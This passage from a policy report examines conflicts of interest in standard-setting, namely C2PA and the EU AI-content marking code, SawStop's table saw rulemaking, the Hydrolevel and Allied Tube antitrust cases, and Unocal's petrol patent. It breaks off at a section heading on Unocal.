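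| C2PA members | What they sell | Main duty under the marking laws |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | AI generators, along with creative software, cloud services or advertising | Mark AI-generated content |
| TikTok | Advertising on a video platform | Detect and show provenance data in California from 2027 |
| Sony, Canon, Nikon, Leica, Fujifilm | Cameras | Offer provenance data on new devices in California from 2028 |
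| DigiCert, SSL | Signing certificates | None as certificate sellers |
| Truepic, Digimarc, Imatag | Verification software or watermarks | None as suppliers |

Steering members join by invitation and pay $27,000 a year, while general members pay $5,000, according to C2PA (2025). Anyone can become a contributor for free. The fees are trivial for the large companies, but the invitation matters because each steering member gets a seat on the committee. Under the Joint Development Foundation's charter for the project, the committee tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, three-quarters of its active members must agree. If all 11 took part, a decision would need nine votes. The six AI companies could not pass a proposal on their own, but any three members could block one.

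The charter commits the group to openness and balance, and it expressly allows members to sell products based on the standard. This is normal for an industry standard, because the companies that know most about image files usually sell cameras and editing software. But members still have a conflict of interest when governments rely on C2PA's specification as a neutral description of good practice. The charter also bars members from publicly disclosing what they learn through the group's work without the group's approval. Outsiders may therefore struggle to learn which company argued for a particular feature, although they can join as contributors and take part in some working groups.

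### How the European code changed

Developers of marking and detection techniques took part in drafting the code, as did AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Six independent experts led the work and published two drafts before the final version. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), published in December, proposed more duties than the final code contains. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in March, dropped some of these and added others.

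| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of each step in making a file | Required where possible | Optional | Optional |
| Forensic detection | Required of companies whose models others build on | Optional | Optional |
| Outside suppliers of marking tools | Had to take responsibility and commit to showing compliance | Had to join the code and show authorities that their tools complied | Need not join; the AI company remains responsible |
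| Extra watermark that anyone can read | Not required | Required for images, audio and video | One of several ways to connect detectors |

AI companies benefited when the drafters made forensic detection optional, because they no longer had to build or buy detectors. Companies that sell detectors lost a guaranteed market. The final rule on suppliers is better for competition than the one in the March draft, which would have required a watermarking company to join the code and satisfy the authorities before any signatory could use its product. Large suppliers could have done that more easily than small ones.

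The drafters received comments from hundreds of participants and did not say who had asked for these changes. They explained in March that they had made some duties voluntary because those duties went beyond the AI Act. That reason is plausible, though companies facing the duties had probably made the same point.

One published submission closely matches the final text. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that belongs to C2PA, asked the drafters to limit certain data to what was "strictly necessary" or what the user had chosen to include. It also wanted companies to be able to remove personal information from provenance records. The final code calls for companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or a user requests it. WITNESS may have influenced that wording, but other groups could have asked for the same thing. WITNESS has no marking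 product to sell, and its concern is understandable because a record of who filmed a protest could endanger that person.

The large companies made their public statements after the drafting ended. Massin (2026), who heads Google's dealings with EU institutions, promoted both C2PA and SynthID in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* but warned that more regulation could harm Europe's competitiveness. Massin also feared that overlapping labels would confuse people. Meta made a similar complaint when it signed, according to PPC Land. If Google and Meta mainly wanted to sell marking tools, they would have less reason to complain about more rules. Both would have to label enormous amounts of content, and any income from marking tools would probably be small beside their advertising revenue.

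### What the free licence covers

The best defence of C2PA's role is that it gives away the technology that the rules make valuable. It publishes its specification, and members must license the necessary patents royalty-free. Developers can also create and check the data with free, open-source software. A start-up that adopts the standard pays Adobe and Microsoft nothing for the technology. The free software lowers the start-up's costs, whereas the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described depends on raising rivals' costs.

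Members accept the licensing terms when they join, which is firmer than a promise that a patent owner makes on its own. Under the charter, a departing member's patent commitments generally still cover technology that was in a draft 45 days before the member left. This makes it harder for a company to steer its invention into the standard and then quit to charge for it.

The licence does not cover certification. Anyone can write a C2PA manifest, but other software will treat it as trusted only if it is signed with a certificate from an authority on the trust list. Those authorities can issue certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, which began in 2025. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant signs a legal agreement with C2PA, submits evidence about its product's design and security, and answers questions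 from the programme's staff.

There is a good reason for the programme, because if a careless company let its signing key leak, someone could use it to pass off a fake picture as a genuine photograph. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to the certification of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The early checks were fairly light because C2PA wanted to start quickly. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that applicants in the first phase only had to declare that they met the requirements. Shanley now describes a technical and security evaluation, which should make the marks more trustworthy but takes more work to pass.

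Google and OpenAI are steering members of C2PA, which decides through its certification programme whether a smaller rival's image generator counts as trusted. This gives them a potential conflict of interest, though there is no sign that they have used this power unfairly, and companies outside the committee can also be certified. The EU code does not require certification, so a start-up that signed its images without it might satisfy the regulator, but other companies' software might still display its marks as untrusted.

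Certificates bring in money more directly. Grove, who runs SSL, warns in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that small teams may be unable to afford the added costs of certification. SSL offers certified products a free basic certificate for one year and 10,000 timestamps, which prove when the software signed a file. A busy service could use these timestamps up in a day. SSL sells a premium tier to larger customers, and DigiCert sells a service that handles the signing for them. Both companies gain from marking rules, but they compete with each other and with other certificate authorities, which should limit what they can charge.

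### Who can read a watermark

Selling detectors for these marks looks less promising. Signatories of the EU code must let people check content for their marks free of charge. If its detector is expensive to run, a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. It may never charge regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups. Suppliers can still sell detection technology to the AI companies.

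Google's position with SynthID is stronger because C2PA's royalty-free licence does not cover it. Massin names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading watermarking tools that use SynthID. A company that depends on Google's watermark would find it hard to switch, whether or not it pays to use it. Its older images would still carry SynthID, and the code requires any replacement detector to recognise content the company has already marked. Google would control technology that its competitors needed in order to obey the law.

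If companies shared a watermark, a journalist could check images from several of them with one tool, and a small developer would not have to invent its own, which experts could easily break. The code is meant to provide the first benefit without making everyone use the same product. By 2 February 2027, signatories must connect their detectors in at least one of four ways. They can adopt a common method for querying each other's detectors, add a readable signpost that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector that any other signatory can join, or propose another solution that works about as well. A common query method would let a small company keep its own watermark and still have other companies' tools recognise it. If most of the industry adopts SynthID instead, the rule will still have made AI images easier to identify, but Google's competitors will depend on Google to identify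 theirs.

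## The table saw maker that asked for a rule requiring its invention

Google's competitors can meet Europe's marking rules without SynthID, but SawStop's competitors might have needed to license its patents to meet a rule that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) considered, on and off, for 22 years. The rule would have required every new table saw to limit a cut to a few millimetres when the blade touched a finger. SawStop, which owned more than 100 patents, asked for the rule and already made saws that complied. It combined the roles of regulated company, lobbyist and seller of compliance more fully than OpenAI does, because few of OpenAI's rivals are likely to buy Promptfoo's tools.

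### How the saw detects a finger

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. The user pushes wood into the blade by hand, and a slip can cut off a finger. Saws come with guards, but people take them off to see the blade better or to make certain cuts.

SawStop's machines put a small electrical signal on the blade. As CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) explains, the human body conducts electricity, so the signal changes when skin touches the blade. A circuit detects the change and releases a spring, which forces an aluminium block into the spinning teeth. The blade's momentum then carries it below the table, and the motor switches off. The reaction usually takes less than five milliseconds.

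After the brake fires, the user has to replace the brake cartridge, which costs about $95, and often the blade. Wet wood and aluminium conduct electricity and can also set off the brake, so the saw has a bypass mode for cutting them.

### From licences to a petition

The inventor, a patent attorney named Stephen Gass, first tried to license the device to established saw makers and failed. In April 2003, Gass and several colleagues petitioned the CPSC to require a system that reduced injuries from blade contact. They had no saw on the market yet, so the rule would mainly have turned reluctant manufacturers into customers. Those manufacturers also became competitors when SawStop released its own saw in 2004.

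Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that Gass also gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators in an effort to get a similar state law, which did not pass. But he was open about his interest in the federal rule. His name was on the petition, whereas the flame retardant makers had campaigned through Citizens for Fire Safety.

The CPSC moved slowly. According to the Federal Register's *Table Saw Blade Contact Injuries* (2011), commissioners voted 2–1 to grant the petition in July 2006, but the agency lost its quorum four days later and could not proceed. Staff spent the next few years collecting better injury data. In 2011 the commissioners voted 5–0 to publish a notice opening the rulemaking. Staff estimated at the time that blades caused 67,300 medically treated injuries a year, at a cost of $2.36bn.

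Underwriters Laboratories, which also writes voluntary safety standards, held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on adding a similar requirement to its table saw standards, but both failed. The CPSC proposed a mandatory rule in May 2017 by 3 votes to 2. *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* explains one of the votes against it. Mohorovic agreed that the injuries were horrific and that the technology could greatly reduce them, but he saw no need to compel people to buy something already on sale.

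### The Commission's calculation

In October 2023, CPSC's commissioners voted 3–1 to publish a revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). In it, the agency estimated that 49,176 medically treated injuries a year cost society $3.97bn, or about $80,650 per injury. Pain and suffering, which the agency valued using jury awards, made up 69% of the total. Amputations accounted for about 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost.

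The method is easiest to follow for bench saws, the portable and relatively cheap kind that make up 79% of sales. Injuries from these saws cost about $2.2bn a year. Dividing that by the 5.35 million in use gives $411 per saw per year, or $3,503 over a ten-year life with future years discounted at 3%. The CPSC compared this with the cost of building in the device, replacing its parts and losing some buyers, which came to $338 to $1,210 per saw. After doing the same for larger saws, it estimated a net benefit of $1.28bn to $2.32bn for each year's sales.

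Those totals are somewhat too high. The CPSC assumed that the device would prevent 90% of the cost of injuries but calculated the net benefit as if it would prevent 100%. Using 90% throughout gives a net benefit of about $1.1bn to $2.1bn, which is still very large.

The rule would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest bench saws, to $400 or more. The agency expected prices to rise by as much as $285 to $700 for bench saws and $450 to $1,000 for larger ones, and it thought annual sales might fall by 17% to 50%.

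For this analysis, SawStop supplied the low estimate of what the device would add to the cost of a bench saw, and the Power Tool Institute, the trade group for SawStop's main competitors, supplied the high one. The benefits exceeded the costs with either estimate, so the CPSC did not have to decide whose figures to trust. The CPSC also tested SawStop's technology, and the blade cut between 1.5 and 2.8 mm into an artificial finger, within the proposed limit of 3.5 mm.

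The analysis was weaker on blade guards. The voluntary standard has required an improved guard since 2010, and a CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found the risk about seven times as high on saws that did not meet this standard. If that is right, many injuries would stop anyway as people replaced old saws, so the device would prevent far fewer. The agency conceded that the rule might then cost slightly more than it saved.

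The CPSC had good reasons to doubt the study's result. The study covered a single year, investigators could not identify the guard in a fifth of cases, and cautious people may have been more likely to own newer saws. Emergency departments also continued to treat about 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, even as saws with the new guard came to outnumber the old ones. In almost nine out of ten of the 2017 injuries, no guard was in use.

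### What the calculation left out

The cost estimates excluded the royalties that other manufacturers might pay SawStop. The CPSC treated royalties as a transfer, because one company's payment is another's income, and said it could not estimate how large they would be. Excluding transfers is standard when assessing whether society as a whole gains, but it means a rule can pass a cost-benefit analysis without anyone finding out how much the company that asked for it will earn.

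If SawStop charged $50 per saw, royalties on every saw sold would come to between $16m and $27m a year on the CPSC's sales forecasts, and the estimated net benefit would hardly change. A $300 fee would bring in up to six times as much and put off more buyers, but the agency would still not count the fee itself as a cost.

SawStop could also have gained as a manufacturer. Its cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023, while the cheapest bench saw cost $139. The rule would have removed the $139 saw from sale and added almost nothing to SawStop's costs, because all its models already had the device. Those are very favourable conditions for profiting from a rule in the way Salop and Scheffman described.

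### Bosch's saw

The proposed rule was a performance standard. A saw would pass if it cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe approaching the blade at one metre a second, whatever device it used. But a patent can cover a general way of achieving a result as well as a particular machine. If a company's patents cover every practical way to pass the test, its competitors need a licence even though the rule never mentions the company.

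Bosch, a German engineering group, tried to build its own version. Its Reaxx saw also put an electrical signal on the blade, but used a small explosive charge instead of a brake. When the signal changed, the charge fired a piston that pushed the blade below the table. This didn't damage the blade, and each $100 cartridge could be used twice, so the Reaxx cost less to reset than SawStop's saw. The deepest cut it made in the CPSC's tests was 2.5 mm.

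In July 2015, before the Reaxx went on sale, SawStop filed a complaint with the U.S. International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. A judge at the agency found that Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents. One was titled "Power Equipment with Detection and Reaction Systems", which would describe almost any device of this kind, although a patent's detailed claims determine what it covers. Woodworking Network reports that officials found infringement despite the differences in how the two saws worked. In January 2017 the agency barred Bosch from importing the saw and ordered the company to stop selling it (U.S. International Trade Commission, *Issuance of a Limited Exclusion Order and a Cease and Desist Order*, 2017). The orders were still in force in 2019, when the agency refused to modify them (*Notice of Commission Determination to Deny a Petition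 for a Modification Proceeding*, 2019).

SawStop had the right to enforce its patents, and Gass had taken the risk of developing an idea that larger companies turned down. But less than four months before the CPSC proposed to require the technology, the case removed the only other saw of this kind from the American market.

### The Commission's answer on monopoly

Many commenters on the 2017 proposal said it would create a monopoly. In 2023 the CPSC replied that a performance standard would encourage companies to invent alternatives, and it pointed to a new system from Felder, an Austrian manufacturer. Felder's saw senses a hand near the blade before they touch and uses electromagnets to pull the blade away.

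| | SawStop | Bosch Reaxx | Felder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Skin touching the blade | Skin touching the blade | A hand approaching the blade |
| How it reacts | A brake stops the blade, which drops below the table | An explosive charge pushes the blade below the table | Electromagnets drop the blade below the table |
| Price | From $900 | $1,300 to $1,500 | More than $25,000 |
| SawStop's patent action | None (SawStop owns the patents) | Import and sales ban, 2017 | Lawsuit, May 2024 |

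The Felder saw showed that another design was possible, but it cost over $25,000, so it was little evidence that anyone could make a competing device for a $400 saw. The CPSC acknowledged that the technology was "dominated by a single supplier" and proposed to give manufacturers 36 months to comply instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, which would have given them more time to invent a device or negotiate a licence. The agency had no power to make SawStop grant licences or to limit what it charged.

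Small companies were the most vulnerable. The CPSC counted seven among the 23 suppliers of table saws and expected them to leave the market if they could not get a licence. Those that got one would pay royalties to a competitor. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, predicted that most or all small manufacturers would leave. It had earlier suggested letting companies keep selling ordinary saws if they also offered one with the device. The CPSC considered a similar option but objected that it would prevent only some of the injuries.

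### The pledge to give up one patent

In December 2023 the CPSC gave the public 30 more days to comment on the revised proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Proposed Table Saw Rule*, Feldman (2023) said he would also have supported 60 days, partly because additional information on intellectual property had only recently been added to the official record. Gass no longer owned SawStop by then. According to CPSC staff, TTS Tooltechnic Systems, a German group, had bought the company and its patents in July 2017.

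Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, reports that several competitors used the comment period to say SawStop had refused to license its technology to them. Stanley Black & Decker, which makes DeWalt tools, wanted SawStop to commit to licensing its patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Those terms would have let SawStop charge royalties, but not refuse a competitor or set any price it liked.

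On 28 February 2024, SawStop promised to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day the rule took effect, and its chief executive, Matt Howard, said that opponents had identified this patent as their "key obstacle" (SawStop (2024)). The patent describes the technology broadly and does not expire until 2033. If the rule had been published in 2024 and taken effect 36 months later, SawStop would have given up about six years of protection and any royalties from the patent during that time.

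The offer still left competitors open to patent lawsuits. It did not cover SawStop's other patents, and the company kept its rights to this one until the rule took effect. American patents restrict making and using an invention as well as selling it, so a manufacturer that built prototypes during the 36 months could have been sued unless SawStop agreed not to.

At a hearing that month, commissioners asked Howard whether SawStop would license its other patents on fair terms. He said he knew of none that would stop other companies from developing the technology, and added, "We are not a gatekeeper," according to *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024). In May, SawStop sued Felder for infringing three of those patents. Feldman and Dziak concluded that SawStop was a gatekeeper and that the rule would cost consumers far more than the company had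 led the agency to believe.

The CPSC had relied on Felder's system as evidence that competitors could comply without SawStop, and the lawsuit over that system made the evidence much weaker. The suit does not prove that every design would infringe, and Felder may have copied something it should have paid for.

### Whether the Commission was right to stop

In August 2025 the CPSC, with Feldman now its acting chairman, announced it was dropping the proposal. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* lists rules that reduce competition among those the agency no longer considered a priority. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025), dated 29 September, contains no assessment of the patents or the estimated benefits. It also withdrew proposals on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, so the objection to SawStop was probably not the only reason.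 Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*.

On one reading, a conflict of interest held up a rule that would have saved thousands of fingers a year. SawStop's patents gave opponents one of their best arguments. If the CPSC's estimates are roughly right, each year's delay cost more than $1bn. Two groups that don't sell saws supported the rule. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the CPSC to finish it as soon as it could, and the National Consumers League (2023) said the agency had never proposed a rule projected to prevent more injuries or save more money.

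SawStop's conflict explains only part of the delay. The lost quorum and the new injury study took up five years. Many woodworkers objected to the price or wanted to decide for themselves what risks to take, and only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported a mandatory standard. The Power Tool Institute's members also had a conflict of interest, since they sold many cheap saws that the rule would have banned.

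The other reading is that the agency was right not to give one company so much power. Miller and Yarborough, testifying for a regulatory research centre at George Washington University, warned that SawStop could charge competitors "whatever licensing fee the market would bear". Nobody had a reliable estimate of that fee, and the commissioners could not have controlled it once the rule took effect.

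The CPSC's figures suggest that high royalties would have been a smaller problem than the injuries. If the device prevents 90% of the harm, the net benefit is between about $1,900 and $2,800 per bench saw, so the benefits would still exceed the costs for the average saw even with a royalty of several hundred dollars. That royalty would still deter many hobbyists from buying a saw, and some might turn to more dangerous tools. The benefits would be much smaller if the study of blade guards was right.

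The concern about monopoly was therefore a better reason to demand licences than to abandon the rule. The CPSC could not order SawStop to grant them, but it could probably have withheld a final rule until the company signed a binding commitment covering every patent a competitor might need. SawStop might have agreed, since it had wanted the rule for two decades and had already offered to give up one important patent to get it. It never had to honour that pledge because the rule never took effect.

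## Two US Supreme Court cases on companies that bent safety standards

Private standards bodies write much of the detail of American safety law, and states and cities often adopt their codes word for word. In 1982 the Supreme Court held one of these bodies liable after two committee officers helped a manufacturer discredit a competitor's boiler device. In 1988 it ruled against a steel company that had packed a meeting with supporters to keep plastic pipe out of an electrical code. Both the manufacturer and the steel company wanted to shut out rivals, so the rulings offer only partial protection against a company that uses a committee to create demand for its own product.

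### How a private code becomes law

By the mid-1980s, more than 420 private organisations had published about 32,000 standards, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed in the second case. A legislature can hire engineers to write rules for boilers or wiring, but it is cheaper to pass a law that requires compliance with a private code.

Many of the engineers who write these codes are volunteers employed by manufacturers. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends their presence on committees if interests are equally balanced and all members disclose their own. But a manufacturer whose product fails the code may be unable to sell it in most of the country, so a seat on the committee that writes the code can help a manufacturer win or keep a large share of the market.

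### The letter about boilers

A low-water fuel cutoff shuts off a boiler's fuel before the water gets so low that the boiler overheats or explodes. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with over 90,000 members, required one on every heating boiler and was law in 46 states. McDonnell & Miller (M&M), which had more than 70% of the market for cutoffs, used a float that dropped with the water. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a cutoff with a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so Hydrolevel added a short time delay to keep the probe from cutting off the fuel whenever the surface dipped briefly.

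In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer, switched to Hydrolevel. Justice Harry Blackmun (1982), in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp*, describes how M&M responded:

1. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met its chairman, T. R. Hardin. They decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and James and Hardin helped draft the question to get a negative answer.
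2. Another M&M vice president sent the letter to ASME under his own name. An ASME employee, following the usual routine, passed it to Hardin.
3. Hardin wrote the reply. ASME's procedures let him do this without consulting the subcommittee, as long as he treated the reply as "unofficial".
4. The employee signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME stationery. It said that with a time delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level.
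5. M&M told its salesmen to warn customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

The reply was wrong about the engineering, because a probe placed high enough in the boiler leaves time for the delay. Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier letter and added a warning suggested by James, who was by then the subcommittee's chairman. Customers remained wary. After The Wall Street Journal reported on the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had helped write the question. His role became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

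Hardin's connection to M&M was less obvious than James's. He was an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT, and ITT bought M&M within the year. A list of committee members and their employers would have shown an insurer and a manufacturer, but not the connection between them.

In 1973, an executive recommended that M&M retain James, praising his skill in getting code-writing bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products" and calling this a planned strategy.

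### Why the engineering society was liable

M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, which left ASME as the only defendant. The trial court ordered it to pay about $7.5m, but an appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated. ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it.

Six of the nine justices ruled against ASME. Five of them relied on apparent authority, the principle that an organisation is responsible for what its representatives do with the authority they appear to have. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME. Blackmun also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for misconduct it had approved, it would be safest knowing as little as possible about what its volunteers did. Only ASME could change the procedures that all its volunteers followed.

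Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had exposed it to damages that would destroy many nonprofits, while the companies that benefited had paid far less. Powell feared that ASME would stop answering questions to protect itself.

ASME had already found a better remedy. It began publishing all the written questions it received about its codes, along with its answers, and in a few cases it found and corrected technical errors during its reviews. A published answer would probably have reached Hydrolevel sooner, and other engineers could have spotted the mistake. Powell was right that M&M got off lightly, but the threat of liability led ASME to fix a weakness that M&M had exploited. The Court also left room for honest mistakes by saying the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation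 with reasonable support in safety.

### The vote on plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to approve a plastic version in its National Electrical Code. Steel companies that sold metal conduit, including Allied Tube & Conduit, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the code. Allied's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the code verbatim and 19 with amendments (*Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc*, 1988, oral argument transcript).

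An NFPA panel approved plastic conduit in December 1979, but the members had to vote on it at their annual meeting in May 1980. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied signed up 155 people, including executives, sales agents and a sales director's wife, and paid their membership fees and expenses. Other steel companies brought more people, which gave the group about 230 votes.

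Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390, and would have won if five of the recruits had stayed at home. Fewer than 800 of the NFPA's about 31,500 members voted, so a few companies could decide the result by paying for some memberships and travel.

Carlon appealed within the NFPA and lost, then sued in October 1981. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules but had "subverted" its consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8m, which antitrust law triples to $11.4m. The trial judge threw out the verdict, and an appeals court restored it. The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by 7 votes to 2, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*.

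Allied had a respectable argument about safety. The lower courts agreed that scientific evidence showed plastic conduit to be hazardous in a fire, and when the NFPA finally accepted the conduit in 1984, it did so only for buildings of up to three storeys. At the oral argument, Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that the steel companies had believed the product was unsafe. In another question, a justice compared packing the meeting to clever politics in Congress.

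Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, replied that the steel companies could have argued against plastic together, and even published a joint pamphlet, if their facts were correct. He objected to the purchased votes. That distinction makes sense, because a pamphlet about toxic smoke could have helped members judge the product, while the vote of a sales director's wife who had joined to vote against it gave them no information about fire risk.

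### Why the right to petition did not protect Allied

Allied's main defence was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after the 1961 case about the railroads' campaign against truckers and a 1965 case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*. Under it, companies do not violate antitrust law by jointly asking the government for a law, even one meant to hurt their competitors. The Court reasoned that Congress had written the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, to regulate business rather than politics. Punishing such requests could also violate the constitutional right to petition the government.

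Allied argued that influencing the electrical code amounted to lobbying governments, because so many of them copied it. Its lawyer added that the railroads' publicity campaign had also reached legislators only indirectly.

The FTC and the Justice Department had answered this argument in their 1986 brief to the appeals court, noting that the NFPA was a private association and that Allied's campaign there involved no contact with officials and no appeal to the public. The agencies compared the case to an earlier one about the telephone company AT&T, which required customers to use a special device with competitors' equipment. AT&T filed the terms with a federal regulator, but a court held that this did not turn its own business decision into a petition to the government. The steel companies could still have lobbied state legislatures directly. Unocal, an oil company, later invoked the doctrine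 to defend what it had told a California regulator.

According to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the Court's holding applies when the harm "flows directly from the private action itself". Carlon had limited its claim to such harm, seeking damages only for sales it lost because the private code left out its product, and not for sales it lost because a government had made the code law.

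### Rules on balance, openness and appeal

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits American standards bodies and approves some of their work as American National Standards. There are about 14,000 of these, according to ANSI's *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025* (2025). The same bodies also publish standards outside this system. The current rules are in ANSI (2025), and ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that they had not changed. European committees follow different rules.

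| Subject | ANSI's rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone directly and materially affected can take part, without undue financial barriers | Taking part still costs time and travel |
| Balance | On safety standards, no interest category should hold more than a third of the seats | A committee that misses this target must seek other members, but the rules call the target "historical" |
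| Dominance | No person, organisation or interest category may dominate | Nobody has to check unless an affected party complains in writing |
| Appeals | Affected parties can appeal over procedure | The body need not hear appeals on technical merits |
| Commercial terms | A standard may not require a proprietary product or a particular testing company | It may require independent testing in general for health, safety or environmental reasons |

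The balance rule makes it harder to do what Allied did, at least where the committee's vote is final. It would not necessarily have stopped Hardin, because he was interpreting an existing standard, and ANSI's requirements for balance and consensus apply when a body approves, revises, reaffirms or withdraws one. ANSI requires each body to have a policy on interpretations, but the 2025 rules do not require two people to check each answer or an officer to step aside when the answer affects a competitor's product.

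Circular A-119, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets policy for federal agencies on using private standards. In its latest revision, OMB (2016) tells agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A standard qualifies only if the body that wrote it has an open and balanced process, hears objections fairly, allows procedural appeals and reaches general agreement. OMB writes that there should be "no single interest dominating the decision-making", but sets no numerical limit on any group.

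Agencies should also prefer performance standards where feasible, and consider whether small companies can comply and whether fees keep public interest groups off the committee. If a standard includes patented technology, the standards body must have a licensing policy that takes account of both patent owners and users. OMB notes that such policies often require licences to be free or reasonably priced. SawStop's competitors wanted a clear licensing commitment of this kind. However, the circular applies only to federal agencies, and many of the governments that adopted the boiler and electrical codes were states and cities.

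### How a balanced committee can be biased

Suppose a committee of 12 is writing a safety standard for testing AI systems. It has four makers of testing tools, four AI developers that would use them, and four members with a general interest. No category has more than a third of the seats, so the committee meets ANSI's target. One of the toolmakers wants the standard to describe testing in a way that suits its product.

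| Category | Seats | Employed by the seller | Tied to the seller in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of testing tools | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| AI developers | 4 | 0 | 2, from companies that share an owner with the seller |
| General interest | 4 | 0 | 2, a consultant the seller pays and an academic whose laboratory it funds |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 4 |

ANSI gives an example of a voting rule that requires most of the committee to take part and two-thirds of those voting for or against to approve. If all 12 members vote, the seller needs eight votes. Without the hidden ties, it would have to persuade seven of the other 11 members. If all four members with ties support it, it needs only three of the remaining seven. If four of those seven abstain, six votes are enough, so it needs only one more. Together, these five can also block any proposal they oppose, because the other seven cannot reach eight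 votes.

ANSI's rules would expose some of this if everyone followed them. Members must disclose outside funding so that the committee can decide whether the funding affects their category, and consultants are usually placed in the same category as the business they represent. Moving the consultant and the academic into the toolmakers' category would give it six seats, two more than the target allows.

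The two developers are harder to catch, because they receive no money from the seller. Anyone affected can ask for each member's affiliation, but the rules define affiliation as the organisation the member represents, not the company that owns that organisation. ANSI lists manufacturers and insurers as separate possible interest categories, so James and Hardin could have counted as members with different interests even after ITT owned M&M. A standards body could address this by asking all members who owns their employer and what the owner's other companies sell.

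### Shutting out a rival and creating a market

Disclosure and balance matter as much when a company wants to sell its own product as when it wants to exclude a rival's. But a committee's voting rule can make exclusion easier. In the example, five votes can keep a requirement out of the standard, but the seller needs eight to add one, and some of those votes may have to come from companies that would pay for it.

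ASME's code also created a market by requiring a cutoff on every heating boiler, and M&M sold most of the cutoffs. The requirement was still a sensible safety rule, and Hydrolevel had no reason to object because it depended on the rule too.

Antitrust law is not much help against an unnecessary requirement that benefits every seller. If a committee required independent testing that achieved little, customers would waste money, but all testing companies could compete for the work. ANSI's ban on naming a proprietary product would not apply either. A requirement worded to suit only one company's tool would be more like the two court cases, because a competitor could show that it had lost business. That competitor would still need the money to sue, and Hydrolevel had gone out of business before its case reached a jury.

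Allied Tube would be hardest to apply once a legislature had adopted the standard. Carlon won damages only for losses that the private code caused on its own. Companies usually have to buy a compliance product because the law requires it, and a seller could argue that Noerr-Pennington protects it from liability for that cost. That argument would be weaker where insurers or large customers insisted on the standard before any government did.

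## The oil company that patented California's clean petrol

In the early 1990s the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, set new limits on what petrol could contain. Unocal, an oil company whose own refineries had to meet the limits, supplied the research behind one of them. It told CARB that its data was "non-proprietary" but did not mention that it had applied for a patent on fuels that would meet the limits. After other refiners had rebuilt their plants to comply, Unocal demanded royalties. It gave up the patents in a 2005 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law, so no court decided whether misleading CARB had broken the law. The usual safeguards in American rulemaking would still do little to expose a hidden patent application.

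### What Unocal told the regulator

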